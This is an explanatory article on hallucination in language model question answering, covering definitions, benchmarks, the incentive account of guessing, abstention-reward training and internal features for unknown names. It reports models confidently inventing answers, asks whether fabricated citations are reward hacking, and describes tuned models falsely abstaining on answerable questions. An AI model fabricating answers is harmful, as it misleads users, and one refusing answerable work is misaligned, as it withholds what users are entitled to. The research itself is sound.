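# Made-up answers in language model question answering, and how grounding in context reduces them

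## What counts as a made-up answer?

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token from that distribution and adds it to the end of the text, and then the process repeats. Producing an answer takes dozens or thousands of these steps. The basic procedure does not look up facts or check sentences against a record.

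A model can draw on two sources for an answer. The first is its parametric knowledge. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output probabilities, and these let it reproduce much of what the text contained, such as capitals, dates and who wrote what. The second source is the context, which is the text given to the model along with the question, such as a passage, a set of records or a page of search results. A model that answers closed-book has only its parametric knowledge, while one that answers open-book also has a context or a search tool. Grounding is stricter than open-book answering because the system supplies a context and requires the answer to rest on it.

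Language models sometimes give fluent answers that have no basis. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, they got three wrong dates. Almost everyone would call these answers "hallucinations", the usual term. Researchers disagree about less clear cases, mostly because they check answers against different things.

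### Two references, four cases

One can compare an answer with the world, or at least the best record of it, or with the text that the model received. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows how these comparisons can give different results. A passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might well call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

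The common terms for the two standards are faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied text, and factuality, which is agreement with the world. An answer can meet both standards, neither, or just one of the two, which makes four cases. Most of the examples come from a news article studied in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The article reports that the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith has won his party's selection for the London mayoral election, and the researchers examined one-sentence summaries of it by several systems.

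- **True and in the text.** Goldsmith won 70% of the 9,227 votes cast.
- **True but not in the text.** One system's summary placed the election in 2016. That is right, but the article does not give the year.
- **False but in the text.** Suppose the article had misprinted the number of votes as 92,270 (it did not) and a summary had repeated the figure.
- **False and not in the text.** The summary that got the year right also named the candidate "Zac Goldwin". There is no Conservative MP of that name.

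If a hallucination is defined as a false statement, the two false cases count. OpenAI's post uses this definition when it describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls them "confident, plausible falsehoods". Other definitions depend on the source text, so the two cases missing from it are hallucinations, whether true or false. Maynez and colleagues count any part of a summary that the document does not support, except paraphrase and what a reader could infer. They call true additions "factual hallucinations" and would accept them where they improve the summary.

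Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make no such allowance in *RT4CHART*, a method for checking answers against retrieved documents. Their reason is practical. If a customer asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support, the answer has to come from the current policy document, because such details differ between plans and change over time. An answer based on the model's training may be right, but nobody can audit it.

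Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators mark up summaries of 500 BBC articles, and over 90% of the material that came from outside the article was wrong. Both standards would therefore count most of this material as made up. The summarization models were small compared with later ones, however, and those with the most general pretraining added the largest share of true material. The two standards probably disagree more often now that models recall more.

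Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination specifies three things, explicitly or implicitly: a reference world *W* that determines what is true, a view *V* of the part of that world available to the model, and a conflict policy *P* for when sources disagree. The evaluator breaks an output *y* into separate claims *C(y)*, and a truth function *T* labels each claim true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if *T(c)* = false for at least one claim *c* in *C(y)*. In the Holmes case, the two researchers are judging the same output but disagree about *W*.

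### An invented example: the Orvale Harbour Museum

A small invented case makes the distinctions easier to handle. The museum does not exist, and neither does anything else in the example. The context is a single sentence:

> The Orvale Harbour Museum opened in 1987 in a former customs house and holds 4,200 objects.

Suppose that the sentence is correct, and that in the world of the example the museum has no branches anywhere.

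| Question | What the passage offers | Faithful answer | Made-up answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the museum open? | The answer | It opened in 1987. | It opened in 1992. |
| Who designed the building? | Nothing on this point | The passage does not say. | The architect Henrik Vaal designed it. |
| When did its Lisbon branch open? | No sign that such a branch exists | The passage mentions no Lisbon branch. | The Lisbon branch opened in 2004. |

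An answer is faithful if the context supports every claim in it. For the questions about the architect and the Lisbon branch, the faithful reply is an abstention, which states that the text doesn't contain the answer or that the thing in question does not seem to exist. Abstaining on the question about the opening year would be a mistake because the passage contains the answer. Researchers call this a false abstention.

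The Lisbon question differs from the one about the architect because it contains a false premise. Somebody designed the customs house, though the passage omits the name, but the Lisbon branch does not exist, so no fuller passage could supply its opening date. One natural reply, "The passage does not say when the Lisbon branch opened", is literally correct but leaves the user believing that the branch exists. Another, "The museum has no Lisbon branch", is true in the example, but the passage does not establish it, so a strict checker would have to mark it as unsupported.

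Definitions also differ on claims that the passage neither supports nor contradicts, such as the invented architect's name, Henrik Vaal. Yu and colleagues sort claims into entailed, contradicted and baseless, and count both contradicted and baseless claims as violations. Under the definition of Liu and colleagues, with the passage as the only reference, the name is an unknown claim, and unknown claims are not hallucinations. Liu and colleagues also classify as unknown a model's claim that Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, has a population of two million. The stricter treatment seems better for question answering, because a reader who receives an architect's name is misled in much the same way whether the passage contradicts it or merely fails to support it. Defining a hallucination as a statement given as fact that the chosen reference does not support covers both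 cases, provided one also names the reference.

### From intrinsic and extrinsic to groundedness

The older literature divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. In their example, the source text reports that the American regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Giving the year as 2021 in a summary is an intrinsic hallucination, while adding that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic one, though it may be true. In the museum example, 1992 is intrinsic and Henrik Vaal is extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues, who used the terms earlier, also call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document without directly contradicting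 it.

This division suits summaries and translations, which always have a source, but a closed-book answer has none. Ji and colleagues noted in 2022 that question answering researchers had no standard definition of a made-up answer yet and tended to treat world knowledge as the source.

In *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule), Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) kept the terms "intrinsic hallucination" and "extrinsic hallucination" but redefined them. An intrinsic hallucination is now inconsistent with the input context, which includes content that the context merely fails to support. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data. They treat factuality separately, so a false answer is not a hallucination if the training data contains the same falsehood. They therefore reclassify TruthfulQA, a well-known test built on common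 misconceptions, as mainly a test of factuality, because a model that repeats a popular myth has learned it from its training data.

This view has some merit, because inventing a fact and repeating a bad source are different faults that need different fixes. But outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume every leading model has trained on. They also ask about things that cannot be in any training set, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, an animal name made by recombining real ones.

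Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, find checking against Wikipedia inadequate for long answers, because a claim may disagree with a Wikipedia article and still agree with something else in the model's training data. They define hallucination by groundedness, counting an output as a hallucination if neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the documents in its context support it. To make this checkable, they require the model to cite sources, then use a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) to find and read each one. An answer can fail because a source does not exist or does not contain the claim. For example, one sentence correctly cites the question set SimpleQA but credits it with "time-sensitive knowledge", although its makers required answers that do not change over time.

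The measurement does not quite match the definition. In practice, *HALLUHARD* tests claims against the published record by having a judge model look for a supporting page on the web. Whether the judge finds one is only indirect evidence of what the tested model's parameters hold.

Applied to the disputed cases, the definitions give these verdicts on an answer to a question that came with a text:

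| Is it a hallucination? | True, not in the text | False, in the text | False, not in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| World as reference (OpenAI; Kalai and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Text as reference (Maynez and colleagues; Yu and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
| *HalluLens* (Bang and colleagues) | Yes, if the task rests on the text | No | Yes |
| *HALLUHARD* (Fan and colleagues) | No, if parametric knowledge supports it | No | Yes, unless parametric knowledge supports it |

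### Hard cases

**Correct guesses.** If the chatbot had guessed Kalai's real birthday, its answer would not count as made up under a definition based on the world, even though it produced the answer the same way as its wrong ones. Under a text-based definition, a lucky guess does count as made up, as long as there is a text to check it against. For example, if a model correctly names the architect of the customs house, the passage still does not support the name. In closed-book answering, a single correct reply doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it.

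**Hedged answers.** A wrong answer can include a warning, as in "It may have been Vaal, but I am not sure." In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the term "hallucination" for confident errors. They audited 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

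Kim and colleagues then split the confident errors by asking the question again in about ten paraphrases that add no hints. If any version gets the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the old trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark. People answer "two", though they know it was Noah. If no version gets the right answer, the error is a confabulation. The split is useful because an error that disappears on rephrasing may not need an outside source to fix it. But the labels apply to questions rather than to single answers, which has odd results. Under the definition as written, a confident falsehood does not count as a hallucination if every other version also fails and one of them gets an "I don't know".

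**Reasoning slips.** A model might conclude from the museum passage that the museum had been open for 48 years by 2025, when the right figure is 38. Fan and colleagues exclude such errors as faulty reasoning. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of annotated Arabic answers, includes logical inconsistency among its five main types of hallucination, although only 1.1% of its errors are of this type. Excluding reasoning errors is reasonable in principle but hard to do in practice, because a checker that sees only the final claim, "48 years", cannot tell a failed subtraction from an invented number.

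**Outdated facts.** Bang and colleagues use the latest Summer Olympics as an example. A model whose training data ended before the 2024 Paris Games would name Tokyo, which is wrong but consistent with its training data. Fan and colleagues also distinguish stale training data from hallucination. The same problem arises in open-book question answering when the passage is old. If the museum has acquired another thousand objects since the passage was written, "4,200" is faithful to the passage but wrong.

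**Silent substitution.** Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, test models on more than 60,000 made-up terms and names. They count anything other than an abstention as a hallucination, because there is nothing to know about something that does not exist. But their framework leaves out answers that describe a real thing instead without saying so, since they cannot tell whether the explanation is fabricated. They still regard these answers as undesirable because users are likely to miss the swap. For example, a model asked about the non-existent "deathinducing excitation" may describe the real death-inducing signaling complex without mentioning the switch. Asked about the Orvale museum's Lisbon branch, it might give the opening date of an actual museum in Lisbon. Each sentence could be true of something, but the user still comes away with a false belief.

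Abstentions can also contain made-up details. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 included false or invented details about related things. Asked about a fictitious "Delta Air train crash", one model answered that the event was not widely known, then described a shuttle-train collision at Los Angeles airport and gave a date for it. A scoring rule that checks only whether the model abstained gives such a reply full marks.

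### Does faithfulness measure obedience?

Fan and colleagues object to judging answers by the supplied text. Keeping to a passage depends partly on a model's ability to follow the instruction to use nothing else, so a low faithfulness score may reflect poor instruction-following rather than a tendency to invent answers. They leave this kind of test out of their own benchmark.

Some definitions make it easy to confuse hallucination with failure to follow instructions. *HalluScan* (2026) lists "instruction hallucination", the failure to obey explicit constraints in the prompt, alongside factual and faithfulness hallucinations. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts an answer as a faithfulness hallucination if it leaves any requirement of the query unmet. By that standard, a model hallucinates if it is asked for a museum's opening year and the size of its collection but gives only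 the year. This seems too broad to be useful, because the answer contains nothing invented. Liu and colleagues keep the two faults separate. In their account, a software agent hallucinates if it reports a "Submit" button on a page that has none, but fails to follow instructions if it sees the page correctly and ignores its task.

The objection is strongest where the added material is true. A model told to use only the museum passage disobeys if it adds a correct remark about customs houses in general, but it hasn't made anything up. A similar problem arises when the supplied text is false. Bang and colleagues observe that when the input contradicts a well-known fact, somebody must decide whether following the instruction or getting the fact right matters more for the application. The objection is much weaker for an invented architect, because that answer is both unsupported by the passage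 and false. An evaluator who wants to separate the two faults can also check whether each unsupported claim is true, as Maynez and colleagues did. The separation hardly matters for the firm with the subscription plans, since its customer receives an unsupported promise either way.

### The word itself

"Hallucination" was used earlier in image processing for detail that software adds to a picture, for instance when it sharpens a blurred photograph. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) notes that such output was literally false and sometimes useful. Machine translation researchers later used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence, and its meaning then broadened. Ji and colleagues defend the analogy with the psychological term because a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text is likewise hard to recognize at first glance.

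Critics of the word "hallucination" object that a language model perceives nothing, so it cannot perceive falsely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Mills and Angell, who call the term an anthropomorphic misnomer, and reviews two replacements. One is "confabulation", the clinical word for filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intent to deceive. Hicks, Humphries and Slater favour the other, "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of talk produced without concern for whether it is true. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) summarises a reply by Gunkel and Coghlan, who point out that "bullshit" is just as anthropomorphic as "hallucination". They don't object to metaphor itself, and think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are better metaphors than "bullshit".

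*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) makes a different complaint about the word "hallucination". It argues that the word obscures the mechanism, next-token prediction, and that psychological names for a fault tend to lead researchers to psychological remedies. The warning is fair, but a new name would not settle any of the cases above. "Confabulation" also leaves unstated what an answer is measured against, and Kim and colleagues have already given it a narrower technical meaning. Liu and colleagues consider "hallucination" too entrenched to replace, and would rather that people who use it state which world they are measuring against.

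## Why does a model guess instead of saying it does not know?

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" None of them searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't match. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said that it did not know. Real expansions exist, such as the Production Guild of Great Britain.

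Kalai and colleagues, who judge answers against facts about the world, explain in two steps why models guess. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, leaves it prone to make up certain kinds of fact even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to abstain, but developers mostly judge models by accuracy, which favours guessing.

### How error-free text produces errors

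A pretrained model that continues the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" will spell the month correctly and may still get the date wrong. To explain the difference, Kalai and colleagues compare generating a statement with a task that looks easier, which is to classify a given statement as valid or not. They prove that a model whose probabilities make a poor classifier must also generate errors. The proof uses these terms:

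- *V* is the set of valid statements, including "I don't know", and |*V*| is their number.
- *E* is the set of plausible but false statements, and |*E*| is their number.
- *p* is the distribution that the training text comes from. By assumption, it never produces a statement in *E*.
- The error rate is the total probability that the model gives to *E*, which is how often it would generate a false statement.
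- The misclassification rate comes from an imaginary test. Half of the test statements come from *p* and half are random picks from *E*. The model serves as the classifier: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise fails.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above this threshold and the share of *p* that does.

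The bound is then:

> error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and the first is to pass a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates any that pass with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. So false statements that pass contribute at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

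Now suppose it rejects a valid statement. Half of the test comes from *p*, so doubling the rate of these mistakes gives the share of *p* that lies below the threshold. The share of the model's own output below the threshold is within δ of that. Little of this output can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest is false. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

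In an invented example, 1,000 people come up equally often, and a model has learned 800 of their birthdays. For the other 200, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 true claims and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000. Each claim about an unlearned birthday gets a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold, so all of these claims are classified as false, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 make up 20% of *p* and hence 10% of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.3% and δ is zero, so the lower bound on the error rate is 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, since one guess in 365 is right.

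The bound holds even for a model that always answers "I don't know" and so never states a falsehood. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) work through this case in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT. All of the model's output lies above the threshold, while almost none of the training distribution does, so δ is close to 1 and the bound holds trivially.

The argument therefore depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying every probability above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling the total to 1. They show that δ equals the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor. If δ is not zero, a slight change in the factor would lower the loss, so training has not finished. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on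 about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration makes a model good at predicting text, but it also makes the model produce false statements about facts it has not learned.

### Why facts seen once set a floor

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday that never appeared in its training sample, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat such a date in their proof as if it were drawn at random after training. The classifier can do no better than chance on these facts, so its misclassification rate is at least about half the share of unseen facts. The bound doubles that rate, so the model's error rate is at least about the whole share.

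Nobody can count the unseen facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often they will come up. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once estimates how often a question will concern a fact absent from the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The exact theorem subtracts small corrections, which total about one percentage point for a billion training examples, leaving δ aside.

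The once-seen facts indicate how many others the sample missed. Models may still remember every once-seen fact correctly. Kalai and colleagues also describe a procedure that memorizes everything in the sample, guesses uniformly on the rest, and has an error rate almost exactly at the floor.

National capitals all appear many times, so the floor on the error rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Book and article references also tend to appear in many places, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause there may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their extreme example of a poor model is the old trigram model, which predicted each word from the two before it. After "completely out of", such a model makes the same prediction whether the sentence is about a woman or a man. If "her mind" and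 "his mind" are equally common, it therefore errs at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records each. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a slope of one half doesn't violate the bound. When they deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, hallucination fell by up to 40%. They also tested fine-tuned language models, where hallucination fell significantly in six of eight configurations. These results support the trade-off between calibration and hallucination, though in a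 setting much tidier than web text.

*Innovation* (2026) restates the theory without referring to the unknown truth. Its bounds use the model's innovation rate, which is how often the model produces something not in its training data. Under the theory's assumptions, a model that produces new statements will, with high probability, produce false ones.

### Why accuracy rewards a guess

None of this explains why the finished chatbots made up expansions of PGGB. Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors, and a model can easily learn to say "I don't know."

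Suppose a model's best guess has a probability *q* of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever *q* is above 0. OpenAI gives the example of an unknown birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses can expect ten correct answers and 3,640 false ones, and it will rank above a model that abstains every time.

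On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, despite making more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

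They also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Benchmarks affect models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose between models, data and training methods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct influence. In training from human feedback, raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward trains the model to produce such answers.

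### Open rubrics

The classic remedy is to penalize errors or give credit for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores *t* and an error scores 0. A guess with probability *q* of being correct scores *q* on average, so guessing is better than abstaining only when *q* is greater than *t*. Setting *t* = 0.75 gives the same incentives as deducting 3 points for an error and giving nothing for an abstention. In general, the equivalent penalty is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

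| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score for guessing | Better choice if abstaining earns 0 | Better choice if abstaining earns 0.75 | Expected score for guessing if errors cost 3 and abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | Guess | Abstain | −2.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | Guess | Abstain | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | Guess | Either | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | Guess | Guess | 0.60 |

No single value of *t* suits every question. Expanding the abbreviation PGGB incorrectly does little harm compared with misstating how many people an elevator can carry. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which each question states its own scoring rule, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. They would add these rules to the leading benchmarks rather than build additional specialized hallucination tests, which developers can ignore.

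A February 2026 experiment on SimpleQA used four frontier models of the time to test which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer; if not, it abstains. The table gives average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Rule unstated, errors cost 0 | Rule unstated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
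|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under plain accuracy with no stated rule, the safeguard lowers every model's score, so a developer who watches that number would reject it. With stated rules, it raises every score. When the stated rule has no penalty for errors, the model should never abstain, so the safeguard picks the better of the two answers instead. An open rubric should allow this change in procedure, but it means the gain is not fully comparable with the result in the first column.

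Stating the rule also helped by itself. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, which call for at least 75% and 90% confidence, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had always abstained, even though the question stated the penalty. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. SimpleQA is a harsh test, however, because most of its questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*. The scores are therefore weak evidence of error rates on ordinary questions.

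### Is hallucination inevitable?

"Calibrated language models must hallucinate", an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, gives a lower bound on how often a model hallucinates, but the bound applies only to a calibrated model, meaning one that matches its training distribution. Further training can break that match, and Kalai and colleagues say that it should. A model with a list of known answers that replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, though it holds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone can find.

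*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites the incentive account alongside a result by Xu and colleagues, who prove that no language model can match a computable ground truth on all inputs. The two results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as hallucination, even "I don't know". Their theorem rules out only a model that always answers correctly, which is much harder than never making up an answer.

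### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

The scoring argument assumes that something in the model tracks how likely it is to be right, since otherwise the model could not abstain below 75% confidence. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this assumption in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, encodes which words go together but has no representation of what it knows. In their view, a token probability reflects how common a phrase is, not whether it is true, and a model that learns to say "I don't know" has learned one more pattern of words, with no basis for using it at the right moment. They conclude that only an outside checker can eliminate hallucination. In their experiments, such a checker compared claims with a structured store of facts, forced the model to abstain when a claim failed, and blocked every false answer.

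Ackermann and Emanuilov's objection is partly mistaken. They say that a model cannot withhold an answer because it must always produce a continuation, but "I don't know" is a continuation. They also present the incentive account as blaming hallucination only on rewards, when half of its argument concerns pretraining. Success with an outside checker does not show that other methods fail.

Their doubt about self-knowledge is more serious, though the evidence is mostly against it. The safeguard above can work without any insight from the model, as long as recalled answers repeat more reliably than invented ones. It raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, which could not have happened if agreement between two answers were unrelated to whether they were right. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models gave reasonably calibrated confidence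 on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The negative scores at high penalties show that either the signal is rough or the models used it poorly.

There is also reason to doubt that rewards cause models to guess. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained and 56.7% in those with further training. This increase is consistent with the incentive account, but Naboulsi had predicted before collecting data that it would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. Models with further training also follow instructions better, so they may simply give more sources when asked, whether real or not. Naboulsi concludes that settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward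 during training.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

Several groups have run experiments of that kind on short factual questions rather than citations. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models under two rewards. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. During training, the model generates a group of answers to each question, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only abstentions and false answers, the two-way reward gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing from them, whereas the three-way reward favours the abstentions.

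The next table gives closed-book results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as shares of all questions, averaged over four question sets. Each abstention figure is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Correct or not | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Correct, abstained or wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

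There is good evidence that incentives cause guessing, at least in small models. Rewarding accuracy alone eliminated abstention and raised the share of hallucinations by ten points, while giving abstention a neutral score cut that share by more than half. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. Its errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9% when abstention was scored as neutral, and rose to 70.6% when only accuracy was rewarded.

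The results also bear on Ackermann and Emanuilov's doubt. If the Llama model had learned to abstain at random, its share of correct answers would have dropped to about 19%. It stayed at 31%, so the model mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Training with the two-way reward still produced a higher share of correct answers, 36.7%. When the abstaining model did answer, it was wrong 40% of the time, compared with 62% before.

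False abstentions are the main problem with these methods. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that supplies retrieved text with its questions, evaluates three models that other researchers had tuned to abstain. Abstain-R1, trained by reinforcement learning, abstained correctly on 87.7% of the questions that called for it, but attempted only 73.1% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without such tuning, matched that rate of correct abstention and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. Another tuned model, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 395 answerable questions, of which the model it was built from had answered 43.2% correctly, so about 170 correct answers were lost. In these models, tuning reduced errors but increased false abstentions, without improving the trade-off between them.

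Too strong a penalty for errors can make a model stop answering almost entirely. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on grade-school math problems with various penalties for errors. Below a critical penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems, about as often as before training. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. An ideal test-taker would instead decide whether to answer each problem separately.

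*KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which a model can learn to abstain everywhere before it has learned to answer. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining scores above average as long as it earns more than an error, however small the difference. Moderate rewards for abstaining seem safer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that they cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

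Some researchers vary the reward for abstaining, which brings training closer to an open rubric. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk score *t* between 0 and 1, and an abstention earns 2*t* − 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and an error −1, a guess with probability *q* of being correct earns 2*q* − 1 on average, so guessing earns more than abstaining exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a similar approach, which adds a sentence about the abstention reward, set between 0.2 and 0.8, to each training prompt so that one model can learn to guess more or less readily on request.

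Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which of its answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this with Qwen3-14B and compared the result with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the system with the trained component answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong, while the system with the filter answered 20.2% and got 23.0% wrong. The component also beat the filter on a second set, NQ-Open, but abstaining on every question would have scored higher than either.

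## What happens inside a model when it is asked about something it does not know?

The experiments with abstention rewards suggest that a model can partly distinguish questions it can answer from questions it can't. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for signs of this distinction directly in the numbers the model computes before it produces a token.

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. Attention heads move information between positions, for example from a name in the middle of a question to the question's last token. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information within one position. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means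 a higher probability. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the model's internal numbers, such as whether the model will answer correctly.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's small Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then analyzed the residual stream with sparse autoencoders, which express it as a sum of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Across all four types, some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The leading known-name feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the leading unknown-name feature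 to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers steered it by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model ran. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time. When they edited the weights so that no component could write in that direction, abstentions fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the steered model made up an answer instead of abstaining as it normally did.

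The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were large, around twice the size of the residual stream, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of what they do in normal use. Still, the autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, so training a model to abstain seems to reuse a distinction that pretraining had already produced.

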